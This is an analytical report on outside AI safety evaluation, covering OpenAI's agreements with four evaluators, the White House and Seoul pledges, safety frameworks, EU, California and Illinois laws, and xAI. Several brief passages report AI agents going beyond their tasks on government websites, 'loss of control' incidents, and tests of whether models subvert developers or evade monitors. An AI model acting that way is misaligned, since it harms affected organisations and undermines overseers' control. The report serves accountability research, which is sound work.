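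Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Contact with outsiders therefore seems to have been part of the case against at least some of them. OpenAI and the researchers dispute whether that contact broke any rule, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would settle the question. The company may have legal reasons for its silence, and the researchers may not know everything it found.

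The consequences for the evaluators don't depend much on who is right. Employees who see the contact person for an outside investigation lose his job, apparently over his dealings with the investigators, will be careful about what they tell the next one. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

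### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which has its own task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems.

Apollo is to send six people for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. There is only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover monitoring. Transluce will look for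 gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. It probably is, but Goodfire may change more at OpenAI than the other evaluators do because it reports directly to people who can alter a training run. The arrangement can still leave the public poorly informed about the problems Goodfire finds.

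The table sets Apollo's terms beside those of the Hugging Face investigation and of METR's team at Anthropic.

| | Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three | Six | Six |
| Duration | Six days, over three visits | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Who sets the questions | Both sides agreed seven; OpenAI chose the dates | METR can report on risks, incidents and practices generally | Both sides agreed four claims, with specific models and periods |
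| Access | Data on request and talks with nine researchers; no use of the main model | Roughly that of internal risk-assessment teams, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and unfinished models relevant to the claims |
| Payment | None, but free model access | METR's policy is to refuse it | OpenAI's general policy is to offer it |
| Power to block publication | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except scope and terms | No veto | No veto on conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence |
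| Grounds for redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidentiality, but not merely that a finding is unfavourable |
| Use of what employees say | Researchers' explanations informed the report, subject to redaction | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to a colleague | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publishing it |

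OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. For example, an engineer who is not on the list but knows that a monitor was switched off for a week can't quietly tell Apollo. If an approved colleague tells Apollo, it can publish the fact only if OpenAI attests to it or the records show it. When OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers would at least know that there was something to ask about.

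These rules make it clear to employees that they need to be on a list, but this is probably not the kind of clarity the dismissed researchers wanted when they asked for it.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's voluntary agreements and thought the four evaluators were well chosen, but he said the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which made the company appear to be retreating from it.

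Charnock and colleagues define employee-like access as parity with the staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. OpenAI comes fairly close to that standard on technical material. The evaluators can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, which is far more than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI falls far short of the standard on access to employees and their internal discussions. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

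The evaluators' access is also narrower in scope than an employee's. An employee who notices something odd in a neighbouring project can look into it or ask someone. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. METR has more freedom, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. Employee-like access ought to catch problems that nobody thought of when drafting the agreement, but these terms make such problems hard to pursue.

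OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. It also has a legitimate worry about secrets, since the same evaluators may work with its rivals. Anthropic shares that worry and withholds its model architecture, so its arrangement is not fully employee-like either. But Anthropic listed what evaluators may not see, while OpenAI mostly listed what they may see, which leaves out anything neither side thought to mention.

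Mowshowitz is therefore right that the November terms do not meet the pledge. It is harder to prove that OpenAI is retreating from it. Korbak said so outright, calling the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly, but he had just lost his job there. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and the November terms could reflect either a cautious start or a retreat. The evidence for a retreat will be much stronger if the next phase still has a list of approved employees and no access to internal messages.

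### Reports since the agreements

Neither METR's embedded team at Anthropic nor any of OpenAI's four evaluators seems to have published findings under the new arrangements by early December. Apollo plans two reports but did not announce a starting date. Even if its four months of work began on the day of the announcement, they would run until mid-March 2027.

In one of its reports of 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the project behind the report had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. McCandlish also defended Anthropic's redactions, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

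Redactions could also leave gaps in the embedded team's reports. Under the old terms, Anthropic could remove anything non-public, including most of the evidence METR valued most. The new categories are narrower, but Anthropic still regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and readers may need those details to judge how fast AI is improving.

McCandlish promised a further report from Anthropic, with new steps to strengthen safety and security. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay, published in early December, listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards the legislation Amodei wants. Both come from Anthropic itself, so neither can show that an evaluator caused a change.

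### What the incident changed and what the outsiders changed

OpenAI made several changes after the Hugging Face attack, at about the time outsiders arrived, but the outsiders should not be credited with all of them. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that OpenAI paused the training of its newest models in July, after the attack, and again on 28 September, after its agents had gone beyond their tasks on US federal government websites. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI only on 29 July, so its findings can hardly have caused the first pause, and the agents' conduct was an obvious cause of the second. The attack also explains why OpenAI deactivated the main model. The company has since reviewed its agents' activity and notified organisations whose systems they had affected, which was also outside the scope of the investigators'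 seven questions.

The repairs to OpenAI's monitoring system are the most likely example of a change caused by outsiders. METR and Redwood found new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it patched those affecting its production safeguards. However, OpenAI was already expanding the system while they tested it and might have found some of the same flaws itself. The Hugging Face investigation had a smaller effect that is easier to trace. The investigators complained about incomplete data, and OpenAI produced a fuller set. This improved the public account of the attack, but there is no sign that it altered a safeguard.

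Altman's pledge has too many possible causes to separate. It came two months after the attack, 17 days after METR's report and on the same day as Amodei's promise. Amodei's promise was probably the most important, since Altman presented OpenAI as following Anthropic. But METR's report had helped make the attack notorious, and without the public alarm both chief executives would have had less reason to promise anything. If that is right, the outsiders had more influence through what they published than through what they told OpenAI in private.

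By November OpenAI was under even more pressure. It had signed the White House accord, and in the week ITPro reported the agreements, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". This pressure doesn't make the agreements insincere, but nobody can tell how much access OpenAI would have offered under less of it.

### Continuous access, quarterly reports and escalation

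In September, Charnock and colleagues proposed terms for such arrangements, before either company had announced its own. They proposed that evaluators have continuous access, because models and internal systems change quickly and someone has to test whether corrective measures still work. Evaluators should examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their development. They should also get any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Until continuous access is feasible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents.

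Outside evaluators rarely get to retest a problem after the developer fixes it, which is the most persistent weakness in the evidence so far. Continuous access would address this. METR's team at Anthropic could retest fixes if the arrangement lasts. Apollo could retest only problems that fall under one of the four claims and that OpenAI fixes within four months.

The paper also proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would publish a response with a plan and later progress reports. Quarterly reports would improve on METR's November review, which came 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. A finding made at a random time would wait an average of six and a half weeks for the next report, and at most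 13, plus time for drafting and redaction. But OpenAI released three major models between late April and early September, so even a quarterly report would often come too late to affect the release of the model it covered.

The paper therefore relies on escalation for urgent problems. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to review the findings and oversee the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed too, particularly serious concerns would eventually go to a government body.

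Evaluators on site see more of a company's secrets, sometimes by accident, and take up time that staff would otherwise spend on safety work. The paper suggests supervision, vetting and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some of these precautions hinder the evaluation. For example, an employee is less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator who has a company escort.

The final stage of escalation also needs a government body that can act on the information it receives. CAISI is the obvious candidate in the United States, but its published agreements give it no power to delay a release.

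## Public pledges to governments and the laws that followed

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The 16 companies promised to:

- attack their own models in search of dangers, and have outside experts do the same;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
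- protect their *model weights*, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of a model;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- mark AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- study AI's risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges gave the companies a lot of discretion. Those signed in July applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, so they didn't strictly cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. The White House didn't define what would count as "protecting children", for example, and it set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

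### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first full attempt to check whether companies had kept these commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They gave a company 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024, rather than journalism or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

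Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring involved considerable judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

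Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as both 17% and 23%, because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. In both cases, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies did next worst on rewarding outside reports of weaknesses, with an average of 34% and eight companies at zero.

The second result is more worrying. A company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, and some signatories do little model development. But a program that rewards people for reporting weaknesses works only if people know about it, so a company that has published nothing about such a program probably doesn't have one.

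High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got most of their points automatically. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the further point for belonging to a forum with evidence that it shared information about risks. That gap looks a lot like ceremonial compliance, although some of the sharing may have been private.

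Two indicators bear directly on outside testing. Half of the 16 companies documented that outsiders had tested their models by attacking them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Their evidence was the testing agreements of August 2024, which show that the two companies had arranged to give access.

### Disclosure and cause

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that secures its model weights well but doesn't disclose this gets 0, while one that publishes a good policy and ignores it may get 1. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

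However, the researchers sometimes disagreed with companies' assessments of themselves. Salesforce said it rewarded outside reports on AI, but its reward programme didn't explicitly cover AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting, because the information-sharing commitment was about sharing more than what is public.

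The study cannot show that signing changed what companies did, because it has no scores for the same companies before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Companies also had commercial reasons to do some of what they promised. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would surely have done without a pledge because it helps sell the models.

The gap between early and late signers probably reflects a selection effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, the only July signer outside the Frontier Model Forum, scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed in September. This is only one company, but its score fits the explanation that early signers did well because most of them were large developers with a lot of published documentation.

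To help answer such questions, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each promise, perhaps six months after making a pledge, and say whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions. Such a page makes an outsider's work easier, but it is still the company's own account, and only the company can say what it would have done without the pledge.

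### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. This promise was easier to check because it called for a document by a deadline. Other companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

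The framework had to set out the thresholds at which a risk becomes "intolerable" and the steps the company would take to stay below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. On its face, this is a much stronger promise than anything in the White House commitments, because it could require a company to stop developing or deploying a model.

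The promises about outsiders were weaker. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces parts of the text, in which companies commit to internal and external red-teaming, rewarding outsiders who find problems, and being appropriately transparent to external actors. The companies set their own thresholds, and no outside body had to approve them or confirm that a model was below them.

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not. The twelve frameworks are still some of the better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. They are public and dated, and they are what the companies had promised. But they can't all be attributed to the Seoul pledge, because some leading developers already had such policies and used the summit to promise governments that they would keep to them. The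 pledge is a more plausible cause of the frameworks from companies that had none before it.

### How little the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Anthropic's framework got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere's the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

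These very low scores are measured against a demanding standard, adapted from practices that nuclear power, aviation and finance have had decades to develop. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the paper, also led the work that proposed the standard. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have themselves agreed to. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where the median is 20% and the combined best is 75%. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, although appointing one requires no new science.

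In Seoul the companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Such a framework fulfills the promise to publish but omits much of what governments wanted in it.

Vague wording also makes a framework hard to enforce. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. If a company commits to pausing when a test gives a certain result, an outsider with the result can tell whether it kept its word, but nearly any decision is consistent with a commitment that it "may consider" pausing. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their promises.

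Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than conduct. A company with a good framework score could still have a poor safety record, and one with a poor score may be more careful than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues conclude, rightly it seems, that the frameworks may be more useful to the companies, for improving risk management, than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account.

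### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Companies have also loosened some of their specific commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds.

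Several of the reviewers are well known for their worries about advanced AI, and Mistral, which got a failing grade, replied that the method penalises companies that release open models. These are good reasons to be careful with the letter grades, but they matter much less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check that finding by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

Anthropic's case is the best documented. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the central commitment to pause if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects the reasons people at Anthropic gave for the change. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and is critical of them.

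Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Critics of voluntary pledges had predicted this market incentive. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost.

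Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old version had also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a test result can force a company to stop selling its best model, the people who interpret the result have a strong reason to find it harmless. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with such pressure, since the company followed up with the five people who had not initially ruled out that the model had reached the threshold.

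If Karnofsky is right, the old policy was more than ceremonial, because people don't feel pressure from a rule they all expect to ignore. But his argument supports another remedy at least as well as the one Anthropic chose. If a company finds it hard to judge its models honestly because one answer would force it to pause, it could keep the promise to pause and let an outsider make the judgement. Anthropic would then have given up control over its own releases, and it would still have faced Kaplan's problem of competitors who made no such promise.

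Gallagher also describes disputes over whether companies followed policies that were still in force. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability.

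The same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said the evaluations of the earlier model applied, then said it had done additional ones and found the updated model safe to launch. It published a report on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week later.

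In both cases, the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it before the release. OpenAI may have meant what it said, and Google may have run every test it should have, so neither case proves a broken promise.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

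The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and stop the models from hacking into systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess separately whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed.

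The accord goes further than the pledges of 2023 and 2024, and most pre-release testing, by calling for checks on the company's own controls as well as its models. It also assigns responsibility for repairs. With GPT-5.5, UK AISI couldn't confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards worked. An auditor with the accord's mandate could in principle have gone back and checked them.

The text leaves most of the important terms open, however. It does not say:

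- what makes an auditor independent, or who may pay it;
- how much access the auditor gets, or how often it reports;
- what standard the controls have to meet;
- whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

The phrase "as intended" makes the third omission worse because the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter is working as intended. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* pointed out that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are also undefined, and that the accord states no consequence for a company that breaks it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* confirms that it is not legally binding and that no federal agency supervises it, but supports the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls.

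The administration set some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories (with SpaceX in place of xAI). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to have" a board committee review compliance by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

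These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But at best, hiring an auditor only gives it access. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The deadline for naming an auditor is also a month before the one for the minimum standards it might audit against. This could be useful if the auditor helps to make the standards stricter, or awkward if it has agreed to the scope of its work before knowing what they are.

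Some of the work had started before the deadlines. OpenAI counts its November agreements towards the accord, but it had promised to admit embedded evaluators more than two weeks before signing. The accord may have made that promise harder to drop, but can't have prompted it.

### Three sets of legal duties

In the European Union, California and Illinois, the law now requires some of what companies had promised. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

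| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed July 2026; first duties January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Main duties: developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Main duties: same thresholds as California |
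| Role of outsiders | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | No compulsory audit | Independent audit every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Europe's rule on independent evaluators

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, has the most direct rule on testing models. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to doing its own tests. Signing is voluntary, but Stelling and colleagues explain that the code is a way for developers to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

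There are two exceptions. A developer need not bring in outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It is also excused if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The second exception could become important because so few organisations can do this work, and because a developer that offered unattractive terms might find that nobody suitable applied.

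There is little public evidence that the code has changed anything. Developers' reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, so outsiders mostly can't read them. Anthropic, which signed the code, gave outside evaluators a week with Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The code's norm of 20 business days applied only to the second model, so in this small comparison the new duty made no difference. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone in September 2025, so a fairer test would use models released after August 2026.

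### California's law and a second framework

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that they do. The state can fine a company for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

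Legally requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. If a company's framework says it will test every new model for 20 days with an outside evaluator, it breaks the law by testing one for only ten. A company whose framework promises only to test models "as appropriate" can test for ten days without breaking the law.

Anthropic's response to the law fits this reasoning well. The company had supported the bill, and shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. Two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from that policy as well.

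The law therefore changed behaviour, in that it produced a new document and a legal duty to follow it, but a document this thin seems to add little to safety. A more charitable reading is that lawyers at any company would advise keeping ambitious goals out of an enforceable text, and that Anthropic was at least still willing to state those goals elsewhere.

A $1 million fine is also a weak incentive for a company with Anthropic's revenue, which Gallagher reports was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. The European maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $600 million.

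### Illinois and the yearly audit

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making Illinois the first American state to require an independent audit every year. New York's law, signed in December 2025, required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough to qualify, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that from 2028 the law will require large developers to hire independent third parties to audit their compliance each year, and to publish a redacted summary. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will also receive the audit reports. According to the National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), they will receive them in full. The attorney general can seek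 penalties if a developer skips an audit, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

The revenue threshold exempts developers that earn $500 million a year or less, however powerful their models are. A young developer could train a frontier model and owe no audit until the year after its revenue exceeded the threshold. Legislators presumably wanted to spare small companies the cost, but outsiders know least about these developers and would learn the most from an audit of them.

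TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois audit would make private auditors decide highly subjective questions. Gallagher worried that audits in general achieve little if the standards are weak, and that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed its compliance framework would probably find that it did, because the framework is easy to follow. Vaguer frameworks make both problems worse. An auditor interpreting a phrase like "as appropriate" can either use personal judgement, which is what TechNet objected to, or accept whatever the company did, which is what worried Gallagher.

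The Illinois law partly addresses Gallagher's objection by requiring a framework to describe how the developer defines its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses independent third parties and how it manages risks from internal use. A developer whose framework omitted safeguards would violate the law. However, the law doesn't set a minimum strictness for the thresholds, so a developer could comply with undemanding ones.

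The ban on false statements may matter sooner than the audits, because it applies from January 2027. Voluntary reviews could then have legal consequences. When Anthropic published its inaccurate summary of the staff survey, the only pressure to correct it came from METR's review. A similar material error after the ban takes effect could draw the attorney general's attention. This might make companies more careful about what they publish, but it might also lead them to publish less or keep reviewers away from the passages most likely to be wrong.

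No developer has yet gone through an Illinois audit, so there is no evidence of what the audits change. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, but it already invites evaluators in, so it has relatively little to lose from a law that makes its competitors do the same. The law could have effects well beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere. That also gives opponents a reason to go to Congress. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for independent verification. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before 2028, the first audit might never take place.

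## xAI and other young developers

The best-known measurement of what a respected partner is worth to a young company comes from biotechnology. New biotechnology firms, like new AI firms, raise a lot of money before anyone can tell whether their products work.

### What a prominent partner was worth in biotechnology

Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational endorsements and the performance of entrepreneurial ventures*, studied 301 young, venture-backed firms developing human diagnostics and treatments. They recorded each firm's alliances and corporate shareholders, and measured those partners' prominence in three ways, using the number of ties a partner had within the industry, its patents, and the advertisements that announce share offerings. They then looked at how soon each firm went public and at the stock market value of the 121 firms that did.

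Firms with prominent partners went public sooner and at higher valuations, and the effect was much larger when outsiders were more uncertain about the firm. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* gives two examples. Invitron went public before it was three years old, and the researchers' model predicted that having Monsanto as a shareholder raised its market value by 91%. Cytogen was six years old and had a similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid, but its predicted gain was less than 1%.

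Prominent companies choose which ventures to back, so part of the benefit may come from their picking stronger ventures. Partners also give practical help, such as experience in getting drugs past regulators, but Stuart and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to status. The difference between younger and older firms partly supports this, because a six-year-old firm could still use help with regulators, though a younger one may need it more. *Which ties matter when?*, a later study of biotechnology firms, found that the value of such ties also varies with stock market conditions. The 91% figure therefore can't be used to estimate what an AI developer would gain.

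Neither outcome shows whether the firms did better science. A young developer can likewise gain from a tie without changing its practices. Suppose a testing agreement brings it $10 million through easier sales and fundraising and costs $1 million to sign, while better safety work would cost another $20 million (invented figures). If nobody checks, the developer gains $9 million by signing and changing nothing, but loses $11 million if it also improves its safety work. Careful and careless developers would both want to sign, so outsiders would learn little from a signature. They would learn more if signers had to publish their test results, because careless developers would then have a reason not to sign.

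### xAI's pledge and its late framework

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. In May 2024 it joined the Seoul commitments, which required it to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the commitments also covered disclosing what its models could do and being open about its risk assessments.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said a revised version would follow within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed without one.

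In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, as with earlier versions, and did not answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed. The draft was the only visible result of the Seoul pledge after fourteen months.

xAI's final framework is dated 20 August 2025. A model card for Grok 4 came out the same day, six weeks after the model. Three weeks earlier, xAI had said it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which contains the rule on independent evaluators. It declined to sign the rest, which it considered harmful to innovation. The EU's legal duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, so the law is at least as plausible a cause of the framework as the Seoul pledge. xAI (2025) published a new version that December, the month before California's law took effect, which strengthens the case that xAI was responding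 to legislation.

The August framework was more specific than most in some respects. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it defined a catastrophe as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and set numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. xAI had worked with SecureBio on the test questions for the biological and chemical limits. This is the clearest sign that an outsider taught the company part of a safety routine.

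xAI's limit for loss of control was lenient. The company would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. On a leaderboard cited in the index, Grok 4.3 scored 48.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 9.9%, where lower is better. The index's reviewers also objected that xAI had no procedure linking a breached limit to a release decision, and no body with defined authority to make that decision.

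xAI did become more punctual for a time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day the model came out. But the company still fell short of its Seoul promise to reward outsiders who find problems. xAI pays up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, but its reward programme excludes problems with a model's behaviour.

### The agreement with CAISI and later models

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*, relaying the newspaper's investigation, reports that xAI had loosened its filters on sexual content while its safety team had only a few people. After American and European authorities opened investigations, the company announced stronger safeguards. Public outrage and the threat of penalties are the obvious causes of this change. xAI's earlier commitments were mostly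 about catastrophic risks, so honouring them fully might not have prevented the images.

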